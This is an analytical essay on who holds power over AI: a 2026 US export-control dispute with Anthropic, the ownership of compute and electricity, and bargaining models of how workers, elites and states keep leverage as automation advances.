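Governments and AI companies first seriously tested their strength against each other in 2026. In April the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. On 2 June President Donald Trump issued an order for a voluntary framework on advanced AI that explicitly created no licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy site, predicted on 8 June that courts would immediately frustrate any licensing scheme that lacked plausible backing in statute.

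Four days later the Commerce Department instead used an existing power, export controls, to restrict Mythos and Fable, the version Anthropic had released to the public. Anthropic withdrew both. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the order as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that access returned on 1 July, so the models were unavailable for 19 days.

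OpenAI was under no such order, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". By 8 July the government had approved a full launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. A request is harder to challenge in court than an order because the company has officially agreed to it.

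A separate dispute did reach the courts. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), describes two rulings. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

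The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Davidson and colleagues worry about the same thing from the public's perspective. Anyone who relies on an AI system, whether a general or a voter, has equal reason to ask who else's instructions it might follow.

In June the state was clearly stronger than Anthropic in one respect. It got the company to withdraw its best products at once, without sending anyone to its offices or data centres, because nobody doubted that it could enforce the order. But Anthropic's compliance is only partly evidence of its weakness. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, which calls the shutdown arbitrary, reports that Anthropic itself had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

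The state was less successful at getting what it wanted from the company. The Pentagon had asked for models without restrictions, but a supply-chain designation only punishes a supplier for not providing them. An official with legal authority can stop a release, but building or retraining a frontier model requires willing researchers. If the government came to depend on one company's models for defence, cutting off that company would hurt the government too.

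Neither dispute showed what would happen if a company defied the state outright. Anthropic and OpenAI had customers, staff and investors who expected them to obey the law, and neither had machines that could replace an army. A company with such machines, or a government that had taken them over, would be in a different position.

The state's advantage in 2026 is also not clearly reassuring, because Davidson and colleagues consider heads of state among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. The government never published its framework for advanced models. The Center for American Progress points out that an administration could use secret rules like these to give its own party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the opposition. The example is hypothetical, and the Center is an advocacy group strongly critical of the president, but a future administration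 of either party could do the same.

Using this power has drawbacks that may limit how long any government keeps a model off the market. RANE warns that the restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals develop and sell competing models abroad.

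## Computing power, energy and control of AI systems

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, and for 19 days the company couldn't sell its best products. Its investors still had their shares, its engineers still had the models, and the chips stayed with the cloud companies that owned most of them. Control of AI might well outrank land, skills or soldiers, but it has at least four layers, and different people can hold different layers.

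### Four layers of control

| Layer | What it lets the holder do | What the holder still needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Shares in an AI company** | Vote on who runs it and collect profits | Managers who obey the board, and courts that make them |
| **Possession of chips and power plants** | Run computations, or cut other people off | Spare parts, technicians and a model worth running |
| **Operational control of a model** | Decide what it does and who may use it | Chips and electricity |
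| **Legal authority** | Permit, forbid or tax all of the above | Officials and companies that comply |

Anthropic is strong in only one of these layers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 the company was using as much compute as 1.2 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit, and owned very little of that hardware. Some of its capacity now comes from SpaceX, which has its own AI laboratory and also rents chips to Google.

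Suppose a laboratory rents 100,000 H100s from a cloud company, which bought them with a bank loan secured on the chips. The laboratory misses its rent. The cloud company can cut it off within minutes, but doesn't get the model. It has no right to run the model and, if the laboratory encrypted the files well, perhaps no way to do so. With its biggest customer gone, the cloud company defaults on its loan and the bank takes the chips. The bank now owns machines that need as much electricity as about 86,000 American homes, and has no staff who can operate them. The laboratory's shareholders still own the whole company, but it has no chips to run its model on. If another cloud company takes the laboratory on the following week, their shares become valuable again.

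Real arrangements can be just as complicated. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors may own part of a data centre through a joint venture, as they do at some sites built for Elon Musk's xAI, and that a company may pledge a cluster of chips to its lenders as collateral.

Which layer matters most depends on what else has failed. While courts work, shareholders can replace a chief executive and a ministry can stop a release with a letter. If the government fell, nobody would enforce the shareholders' rights, much as nobody enforced the title to a Russian estate in 1918. The people at the site would then decide what the chips did, provided they could keep the power on. If only the currency failed, the bank's loan would shrink in real value, as German mortgages did, and the cloud company would gain substantially.

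*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that a country's independence in AI consists of operational control, meaning that its own people can observe a system, decide what it should do and act on that decision. Laws that keep data in the country don't provide this control. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites research showing that such laws can make a country look more independent than it is, because control also depends on who owns the chips, who supplies them and where they are located. It also describes a census of public cloud computing that divided the world into a "Compute North" able to develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mostly only run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity.

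### Who owns the chips

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holding at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. That figure excludes smuggled chips and the capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad, but smuggling would have to involve millions of chips to close much of the gap.

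The firms that use the most compute at the frontier are not always the ones that own it:

| Laboratory | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Plausible range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| **Google DeepMind** | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| **Anthropic** | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
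| **Meta Superintelligence Labs** | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| **SpaceXAI** | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

These are estimates from company disclosures, financial filings and analysts' reports, and the ranges are too wide to say whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind was ahead.

The big owners of computing power are still buying more. In October, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a Bloomberg count of the same five companies' future spending commitments. Alphabet, Google's parent, had committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta more than $800 billion. The spending has pushed both into negative free cash flow, meaning more cash is going out than coming in.

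The $3 trillion is a poor guide to what these companies will own. About $1.3 trillion of it is for leases that haven't started, some of which run for 30 years, and when a lease ends the building normally belongs to someone else. The other $1.9 trillion covers equipment and energy, but also things unrelated to data centres, such as content deals. A Morgan Stanley analysis reported in Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) also reached roughly $3 trillion, but for seven companies including Nvidia, and counted a further $770 billion of debts and leases already on their balance sheets. The two $3 trillion figures overlap heavily, so they shouldn't be added together.

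A 30-year lease with rent fixed in dollars is also similar to a debt, so inflation would reduce the real cost of the rent and falling prices would increase it.

### Compute as money

Compute resembles money because its owner can turn it into many different things. With a capable model, the same chips can be used to draft a contract and then to look for a new drug. Someone with dollars can buy both, but only from people who accept dollars, while the owner of the chips doesn't need a seller because the machines do the work. If every currency failed, a data centre with its own power plant could still be used to design a bridge. Like cigarettes in a prisoner-of-war camp, compute can be either traded or used directly.

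Restrepo's model, in which AI can do all work given enough compute, supports the comparison. In the long run, leaving aside some work that may stay with people, total output in the model is

Y = A(Q + H)

Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute needed to replicate everyone's labour, and A is the output of one unit of compute. The rent from a unit of compute settles at A, so it buys the same quantity of goods however large the economy becomes, whereas few currencies have kept their purchasing power over a century.

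That stability depends on Restrepo's assumption that, as software improves, the compute needed for each kind of work falls to a final level and stays there. Until then, the value of a unit of compute can change a lot. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to tax AI, gives the example of a company that improves its model so that generating 1,000 tokens of text takes half as much computation. The text is worth the same as before, so each unit of compute is twice as productive. But if customers don't want any more text than before, half the chips will sit idle and their owners will start cutting prices.

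*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) uses a purely theoretical model to work out when this ruins the owners of compute. In a simple version, output is A√(KZ), where K is a fixed stock of 100 units of compute, Z is everything else that goes into production, and A is how good the technology is. Customers want 100 units of output and no more. If A is 1, producers need 100 units of other inputs, and competition gives the owners of compute an income of 100 too. If A rises to 10, producers need only 1 unit of other inputs, and the owners' income falls by 99%, to 1, even though the stock of compute hasn't grown.

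The result reverses if compute puts a hard limit on how much anyone can produce and customers still want more. In Song's simulation of that case, income from compute rises by about a third as the technology improves. This requires both that chips are scarce and that people keep wanting more computing than the chips can do. Demand has exceeded capacity lately, but nothing guarantees that it will for a particular chip in ten years.

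### Keeping compute for ten years

Nobody can save computing time the way they save money, because an hour in which a chip sits idle is lost. Owners can store the chips themselves, but chips become outdated quickly. One of Google's seventh-generation chips, for example, performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an Nvidia H100.

Rivals' growth can set back an owner of AI chips more than the chips' ageing does. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025. A laboratory that matched OpenAI at the end of 2023 and then stopped buying chips would have had 6% as much compute as OpenAI two years later, even if all its chips still worked perfectly. This hardly matters to someone who wants a machine to manage a household or a small firm, but anyone who wants to use such machines to influence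 other people has to keep buying chips to keep up with rivals.

Chips also need electricity. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, which is nearly as much as an average American home uses. A private owner running ten H100s would need as much electricity as eight or nine homes.

Owners of AI compute also depend on their suppliers. Apart from Google, which designs its own chips, the big American owners have bought most of their AI compute from Nvidia. When tighter US export controls led to a pause in official sales of Nvidia chips to China, the chips already in Chinese data centres kept working, but their owners couldn't freely replace them. Huawei has since become China's largest source of AI computing power, at least on paper.

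Unlike gold, then, compute produces something every day, but its owner has to keep supplying it with power and replacing old hardware. *ClawCoin* (2026) proposes a currency for AI systems that would track the cost of compute. Holders would not have to run or replace hardware themselves, but they would again rely on an issuer.

### What happened to the landowners

In Restrepo's model, nearly all income eventually goes to compute, but not necessarily to the people who own compute now. Before the Industrial Revolution, most capital was land, and a small landowning class held most of it and ran the government. Canals, railways and factories needed enormous investment, which this class was better placed than anyone to supply. Yet it lost its dominant position over the next one or two centuries, in many countries without any violence. Some people expect the same to happen to today's owners of capital,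 or even to humanity as a whole.

In the proposed explanation, landlords could estimate what a field would yield, so they could set a farmer's rent high enough to take nearly all the surplus, but they knew much less about what a cotton mill would earn on the same land. Suppose a field brings in 10 a year from a farmer, and a mill on it would make 200. A landlord who knew this and had no competitors could ask for almost 200, but if a neighbour would let an equally good field for 12, the mill owner would pay about 12 and keep the rest. Mill owners also hardly needed the landlords' money, because they often started with a small loan and reinvested their profits. Landlords who did want to invest in industry couldn't buy a share of everything, because much of the growth came from new firms that outsiders knew nothing about.

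Growth then dilutes the old owners' share. Suppose they start with all the wealth in an economy that keeps doubling. Each time, a fraction c of the new wealth goes to people in proportion to what they already own, and the rest goes to newcomers. Each doubling multiplies the old owners' share by (1 + c)/2.

| Part of new wealth going to existing owners | Old owners' share after five doublings | Old owners' wealth (start = 1) |
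|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 31.2 |
| 90% | 77% | 24.8 |
| 50% | 24% | 7.6 |

Even a 1% leak to newcomers would eventually end the old owners' dominance, but on these assumptions they would keep at least half of everything for 138 doublings, by which time the economy would be more than 10⁴¹ times its original size. Dilution therefore matters in practice only if the leak is large. In the bottom row, the old owners are nearly eight times as rich as before but have lost three-quarters of their share. Their position is roughly that of a duke's descendant who lives more comfortably than the duke did but has no say in who governs the county.

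The history is also more complicated than this argument. In Britain many landowners owned the coal under their fields. The Duke of Bridgewater built a canal in the 1760s to carry coal from his own mines to Manchester, railway companies had to buy land for their routes, and the Grosvenor family's fields west of London became Mayfair and Belgravia. Owners of ordinary wheat land did much worse once cheap North American grain arrived in the 1870s. Landowners lost political power partly because more people got the vote and, in other countries, because revolutionaries took their land, so faster-growing capital can't explain all of the decline. Examples of aristocratic families that are still rich are also subject to survivorship bias, because the families that sold their estates are harder to name.

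How well the comparison fits AI depends on how much established owners are losing to newcomers. So far the evidence is mixed. The five biggest owners' share of compute rose by eight percentage points in less than two years, and nobody can start a frontier laboratory with the kind of loan that once bought a mill. But OpenAI and Anthropic didn't exist in 2014, and both now operate on a similar scale to Google's laboratory. Someone with savings in an ordinary stock market fund had a stake in Google all along, but couldn't buy shares in either newcomer on an exchange during its early years.

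In the boldest version of the comparison, AI systems are the mill owners and all of humanity is the aristocracy. For that to happen, AI systems would have to keep what they earn, and the law doesn't currently recognise them as owners of anything. As long as their earnings belong to someone else, any power that today's elites lose goes to the people who own the newest systems.

### Value at the next bottleneck

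On a rival view, "capital" is too broad a category to be useful here. An ice-cream van and a rare-earth refinery are both capital, but if AI makes skilled work available to anyone who can pay for electricity, only the refinery's owner gains much. On this view, value moves to whatever is currently limiting the spread of AI, and shifts elsewhere once that limit is removed.

Memory chips fit this description very well. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main type of computer memory, was nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments grew by only about 4%. That implies an average price about four and a half times as high. Samsung made a record quarterly profit of $80.5 billion, according to Fortune's *AI's insatiable appetite for chips* (2026). SK Hynix, its Korean rival, had record quarterly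 revenue of $78.3 billion. Both companies are in this position because of what they manufacture, and neither needs to have the best AI model.

Profits like these also pay for new factories, whose added supply will end those profits. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports the company's own forecast, and SK Hynix, as a seller, has some interest in persuading customers to sign long contracts now. Even if the forecast is right, 2030 is not far away. Owning a bottleneck gives lasting power only if other people need decades to find a way round it, or if the owner is good at spotting the next one.

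In Song's model, cheaper AI raises the rent on scarce things such as land only if people's total spending on AI-made goods falls. Suppose people spend 40 on these goods, and the price drops by 90%. If they then use five times as much, they spend 20 and can bid the other 20 for land. If they use twenty times as much, they spend 80 and have less left for land than before. Compute has roughly followed the second pattern, with spending soaring even as the price of a given piece of work has fallen.

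The next bottleneck could even be people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one of Restrepo's assumptions, so that compute can do all mental work but at least one essential physical task always needs a human. Output is then

Y = A · C^(1−β) · P^β

where C is mental work, P is physical work, and β is the weight of physical work in production. In a competitive market workers receive the share β of all income, however much compute there is. With β at 0.2, they would keep a fifth of a rapidly growing economy. This is a large effect from a small change, and it shows how much of Restrepo's gloomy result for workers depends on robots eventually being able to do everything. But "always" is a strong word to use about a task that a robot merely can't do yet.

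### Power plants and places in the queue

Electricity is increasingly the bottleneck for new data centres in the United States and parts of Europe. Aldern (2026), in *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*, reports that the largest kind of data centre uses at least 10% of the electricity sold in at least four American states. In *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), BloombergNEF expects data centres' worldwide electricity demand to quadruple by 2035, to 2,354 terawatt-hours a year, or 7% of all consumption.

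A new power plant may wait years for permission to connect to the grid. Only 14% of the generating and storage capacity proposed for connection in the United States between 2000 and 2018 was operating by 2023, according to Milken Institute's *The Deal Behind-the-Meter*. At the end of 2023, about 2,600 gigawatts were waiting to be connected, more than twice the country's installed capacity.

Chip owners have responded by moving into electricity generation. In March 2026 Alphabet completed its $4.75 billion purchase of Intersect, a developer of solar, wind and storage projects, which allows it to build power plants beside its own data centres. Amazon outbid a regulated utility for a solar farm. The developers of 46 planned American data centres, with about 30% of all planned capacity, intend to generate their own electricity. Most on-site power will come from gas, because gas plants take up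 less land than solar panels and can run at night.

The same companies therefore increasingly own both the chips and the power plants that power them, an arrangement the law does not yet fully cover. Electricity that never enters the public grid falls outside both the wholesale market that federal regulators oversee and the retail sales that states oversee. Texas passed a law in 2025 that makes some sites with their own power plants pay for transmission, but it left the utility commission to set the rates, with no deadline.

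Several governments have stopped treating grid connections as something to sell. BloombergNEF reports that applicants in Singapore must serve national strategic objectives, that Spain ranks applicants by sustainability, and that German grid operators give more weight to how ready a project is. None of the three considers price, although the French utility EDF does in its tender for sites. This is a small example of officials allocating something AI companies badly want, in rich countries with sound currencies. Money still helps indirectly, since a company that fails to get a connection can try to buy a company that already has one.

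## Bargaining power during the transition

A company that owns chips but has no grid connection has to make a deal with someone who has one. The terms depend largely on what each would get by walking away, which economists call its outside option. Workers and the owners of the machines they work with also have outside options, and AI could change both at once.

### Walking away from a bargain

Suppose workers and owners produce 100 together. If they can't agree, the workers can get 20 from odd jobs and gardens, and the owners can get 10 from the few machines they can run themselves. Agreement is therefore worth an extra 70. In the simplest version of a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed, each side gets its outside option plus half of the extra:

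workers' income = W + (S − W − O)/2

S is what workers and owners produce together, W is what workers could get without the owners, and O is what owners could get without the workers. Automation raises O almost to S, because owners can produce almost everything alone, and lowers W, because it takes over most of the odd jobs that workers could fall back on.

| | Before automation | After automation |
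|---|---|---|
| **Workers' outside option** | 20 | 2 |
| **Owners' outside option** | 10 | 95 |
| **Extra from agreeing** | 70 | 3 |
| **Workers get** | 55 | 3.5 |
| **Owners get** | 45 | 96.5 |

The workers lose 51.5. Of that, 9 comes from the fall in their own outside option and 42.5 from the owners' new ability to do without them. If the workers had kept their outside option of 20, the two sides would make no deal, because 20 and the owners' 95 add up to more than 100. The workers would then get 20, which is more than the 3.5 they end up with but far less than the 55 they started with.

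Growth alone doesn't help the workers. If the joint product rose to 1,000 and the owners could make 995 of it alone, the workers would still get 3.5, but they would get 51 if the owners could make only 900 alone. The workers' pay depends on how much they add, which is also why the price of compute caps wages in Restrepo's model.

The example treats all workers as one party. An employer loses very little when a single accountant walks out, so the 55 applies only if accountants have a union or are at least in short supply. The even split is also an assumption, since the side that can wait longer usually gets more than half.

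The model also leaves out votes, violence and norms. Workers who can't stop production may still be able to elect a government that taxes the owners, or to destroy the owners' property. Employers may pay more than they have to because paying less would be shameful. Pensioners don't fit the model, because they get a regular income from people who could produce just as much without them.

### A promise to share later

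The owners in the right-hand column could still promise the workers 30, and might mean it. But once they can produce 95 alone, they have no economic reason to keep the promise. This is a commitment problem, in which a party that is gaining power can't bind itself to terms it will later be able to ignore.

*Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), uses this problem to explain why states fight even when both would prefer a peaceful deal. In a simple case of its model, two states divide an income of 10 a year. They value each year's income at 0.9 of the previous year's, so 10 a year forever is worth 100. A war would give the winner all the income from then on and cost each side 20. One state is declining, and its chance of winning is 70% now but only 30% from next year.

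If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50. If it waits, a war will be worth only 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10, so the rising state can then keep the peace by offering just 1 a year. Even if the rising state hands over the whole 10 this year, waiting is worth only 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19.

A permanent split of 6 and 4 would be better for both. The declining state would get 60 instead of 50, and the rising state 40 instead of the 10 it could expect from a war now. But the rising state would cut the 6 to 1 as soon as it could, and both know it. In Fearon's account, the declining state therefore attacks, although nobody has threatened it, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

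The declining state's choice depends heavily on how fast power shifts. If its chance of winning fell only from 70% to 65%, waiting would be worth 50.5, and the state would keep the peace. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) finds the same mechanism in several models of wars, coups and democratic reform, where bargains break down because power shifts far and fast.

A rising state can reduce the problem by giving away part of what is making it stronger. Fearon interprets an old custom of European diplomacy this way: states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too. In the reverse case, a state is asked for a concession that would make the other side stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use them to press for more, and war followed.

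### Why elites gave up their monopoly on voting

A similar problem can arise inside a country. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that rich people who controlled a government let the poor vote because they feared revolution, even though they knew the poor would probably tax them. They argue that promising payments to the poor couldn't prevent a revolution, because everyone expected the payments to stop once the danger had passed.

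Suppose the rich can afford to pay the poor 10 a year, and that receiving this every year is worth 100 to the poor today, with 10 coming from this year and 90 from all later years. A revolution would be worth 40 to them after allowing for the destruction. The poor are well enough organised to revolt this year, but will be in only one later year out of ten. If the rich keep power and pay only when threatened, the payments are worth 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 19, so the poor revolt. If the poor get the vote, they can set the tax themselves every year, even when they are too disorganised to revolt. The vote is therefore worth the full 100, and they do not revolt.

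If the poor could revolt every second year, the payments would be worth 55 and the rich could keep their monopoly on power. A better organised working class may therefore be less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, created a welfare state before it became a democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that they have since corrected the proposition stating when each outcome occurs.

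"Why did the West extend the franchise?" relies especially on the words of Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's reform bill in 1831 and spoke of preventing "the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that the paper misreads Grey and points out errors in how it presents the evidence. Grey's speech is weak evidence even if the paper reads it correctly, because he had to persuade people who disliked reform.

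After later reforms widened the vote further, British taxes rose from 8.1% of national product in 1867 to 18.8% in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. The First World War may explain part of the tax increase, however, and widening the vote doesn't always help the poor this much. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues find in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* that democracy has ambiguous effects on inequality. In a later model, Acemoglu and Robinson describe a "captured democracy", in which elections continue but economic institutions still favour the elite.

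### Haystacks and the election of 1831

Britain's parliamentary reform of 1832 allows a more direct test of whether fear changed votes. From August 1830 to the following spring, landless farm labourers in southern and eastern England burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and extorted money from farmers and parsons. These were called the Swing riots, after "Captain Swing", the made-up name used to sign threatening letters. The rioters were mostly angry about low wages and unemployment, and there is little sign that they shared a view on Parliament.

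Most of the riots happened between two general elections. The second, in spring 1831, was in effect a referendum on Grey's bill, which the Whigs supported and nearly all Tories opposed. At most 3% of the English could vote. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They tested whether the Whigs and their few Radical allies did better where there had been more riots.

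Across all constituencies, these parties' average share of seats rose 13.7 points, from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. Aidt and Franck estimated the effect of the riots in three ways.

| Method | Estimated effect | Part of the 13.7-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Adjusting for earlier Whig support, patronage, population, trades and other differences** | 0.47 points per riot | About 4.5 points |
| **Matching places that had more than one riot with similar places that had one or none** | About 14 points where there was more than one riot | About 11 points |
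| **Using only differences in riots that follow from travel time to Sevenoaks, where they began** | 2.53 points per riot | About 24 points |

The last method uses the fact that riots spread along the roads from Sevenoaks, a village in Kent. Distance from Kent had no obvious link to support for reform, so it should separate the effect of the riots from whatever else made a place restless. But places had an average of 9.5 riots nearby, so the estimate implies that reformers would have lost ground in 1831 without the riots, which is hard to believe. Distance also predicts riots much less well once the researchers adjust for latitude and longitude. The other two estimates are more plausible, and they still imply that the riots produced between a third and four-fifths of the swing.

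Aidt and Franck also looked for the same pattern where it shouldn't exist. Riots didn't predict the results of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them, and riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect in 1831. Voters seem to have reacted to unrest they could see, such as burning haystacks.

The labourers who set the fires got nothing from the reform, which raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6% by adding people with property. Aidt and Franck suggest that a limited reform may have appealed to voters because it could separate radical leaders from the rural and urban poor. This fits the idea that elites share power out of fear better than the idea that they share it with the people they fear.

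Fear was also only one of several pressures. In March 1831, before the election, the bill had passed a vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. Aidt and Franck find in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* that rural riots did not affect how members voted. Violence in the cities had some influence, but petitions and peaceful meetings mattered more, and some members supported the bill because they stood to gain from it. With a majority of one, any of these influences could have decided the result.

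### The intelligence curse

British landowners in 1831 still needed labourers to bring in the harvest. An owner of fully automated farms wouldn't need them, and with automated security forces might not fear a riot either. Some people who expect AI to replace most workers call the likely result the intelligence curse. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies.

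On this argument, governments and firms invest in people because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten whoever is in charge. A government pays for schools because educated workers earn more and pay more tax, and a software company pays for free lunches because its engineers could leave. If AI does the work, neither gets a return on this spending. A government that kept paying for schools out of taxes on AI companies might also fall behind a rival that spent the same money on more AI.

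No one will pay a human teacher's salary if parents have no income and the state has no reason to fund the school, even though parents may well prefer a human. This is the reply to the usual objection that people will always want some jobs done by humans. Oil states at least expect demand for oil to fall one day, which gives them a reason to develop other industries and educate people to work in them, but a state living on AI might never need to.

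Oil states vary more than the argument suggests. Norway has a great deal of oil and is among the best places in the world to be poor. Autocracies with oil also differ from one another. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had natural resource income of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and autocrats had ruled both since the 1970s. Oman built up public services and cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the president's circle kept most of the money, and infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. One explanation is that autocrats spend on the public when they think their survival depends on it. If so, income from oil or AI would remove an economic reason to look after people, but the political reason could remain.

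Trammell and Ho (2026) argue in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that the pessimistic view may be too fatalistic. Nearly every rich country already makes large payments to people whose work has little market value, including the destitute, the disabled and above all the elderly. Such payments don't have to stop when more people need them. Rich taxpayers already fund a legal system that punishes any of them who cheat, and each complies because the others would punish a refusal.

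This is a good reply to the claim that governments never support people who don't produce anything, but a weaker reply to the worry about power. Pensioners vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners, so both groups have their own reasons to protect pensions. The owner of a robot factory doesn't expect to become unemployed, and so lacks a similar reason to protect payments to people who are. Today's payments also come from states that still need most of their citizens to work and, in many countries, to serve in the army. Nobody has yet seen whether the payments would last in a state that no longer needed its citizens as workers or soldiers.

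### From basic income to off switches

Trammell and Ho order the main proposals for sharing AI income by how much control people would have over the capital that produces it, and each proposal has a different weakness.

| Arrangement | What people control | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| **Philanthropy by the owners** | Nothing | The owners change their minds |
| **Basic income** | Their votes for the government that taxes the owners | A new government cuts it, or the owners escape the tax |
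| **Public fund that owns shares** | Their votes for the government that manages the fund | The government keeps the dividends |
| **Personal shares in companies** | The shares, and perhaps votes at company meetings | Holders sell, or courts stop protecting shareholders |
| **Personal capital with off switches** | Particular machines, which their owners can stop | Someone disables the switches |

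If an AI company moves abroad, the country loses much of its power to tax the company, but a public fund that owns shares in it still receives dividends. Giving the shares to individuals has the further advantage that the money doesn't pass through the government. However, individuals may sell their shares unwisely. A family that sells them to pay for a new roof has no income left to live on, so a government might restrict sales.

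Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might hand out capital directly instead of paying everyone cash and letting those who want capital buy it. People used to living on wages may save too little. Widespread ownership may protect everyone, including people who would rather have spent the money, from a few very powerful owners. And a large fund can buy things that small investors can't, such as stakes in private companies.

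Off switches might strengthen workers' position in a Nash bargain, much as strikes do now, though Trammell and Ho admit that the switches sound cartoonish. Suppose the switches could stop enough machines to cut the owners' outside option from 95 to 60. Workers with an outside option of 2 would then get that 2 plus half the surplus of 38, for a total of 21, which is six times what they would get without the switches.

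Letting people switch off the machines that earn them income would have the same difficulties as a strike, and worse ones. They would lose that income while the machines were off, so millions of people would have to act together and be prepared to go without it. An enemy who broke into the system could shut down a country's hospitals. Whoever maintained the switches could quietly disconnect them, and people might find out only when they tried to use them. A brief, limited stoppage seems a more believable threat than destroying the machines, and it would do less damage if something went wrong.

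### How fast leverage runs out

The Nash example also gives a rough estimate of the value of delay. Suppose workers will get 55 a year until automation arrives and 3.5 a year afterwards, and both sides value next year's income at 0.9 of this year's. If automation is five years away, those payments are worth as much as a permanent 25% share of output starting today. The equivalent share is 13% with two years left, 9% with one year left, and 3.5% once the machines are running.

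So workers could trade some of today's wages for a lasting stake, but they will have less to offer each year. They also can't rely on a promise of 25%, for the reason Fearon gives. The owners would have to hand over something now that will keep its value, such as shares, board seats or a vote on how the company uses its models.

Different groups will lose their leverage at different times. Researchers at AI laboratories may have the most now, because building a frontier model still takes willing experts, but they are also helping to automate their own work. Accountants will probably lose theirs before plumbers. Electricians are in a strong position while companies are rushing to build data centres, and could lose it simply because the boom ends. A landowner with a good site has leverage until the sale, and the local government gains some once the data centre is built, because it can't be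 moved. Refusing orders gives soldiers and officials leverage only until a ruler can manage without them. Voters may keep their leverage longest, but only if elected governments can still make AI companies obey the law.

An early agreement may not last. Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that the poor can't lose the vote once they have it. But France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, then took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and had a coup in 1851. Agreements are harder to undo when many people hold part of what they were promised and can defend it in more than one way. For example, a family that owns shares, votes and can go to court is harder to dispossess than one that only receives a monthly payment.

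Early agreements can also be hard to change later, even if they pay too little or leave people out. Workers who accepted a fixed payment of 5 a year when output was 100 would receive 5% of output. If output then rose tenfold, they would receive only 0.5%, and the owners could use the signed contract to refuse them more. A 5% share would have risen to 50. A US fund that paid only American citizens would not help a call-centre worker in Manila who lost their job to the same machines, and its beneficiaries might later vote against including anyone else.

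Waiting brings better information about which companies will matter and how much there is to share. Trammell and Ho expect technology to create new ways of giving people control over machines, but they also warn that the politically feasible options may begin to shrink. A government could try to get the benefits of both waiting and acting early by taking a small percentage of shares in many companies now and deciding later how to divide them.

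### Selling information together

People who write, report, photograph or do research have a different kind of leverage, because AI companies want what they produce. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that these people negotiate as groups. An organisation that its members trust would bargain with AI companies over payment, permitted uses of the material, and what the companies must report. Users of AI products could also bargain collectively over the records of their conversations.

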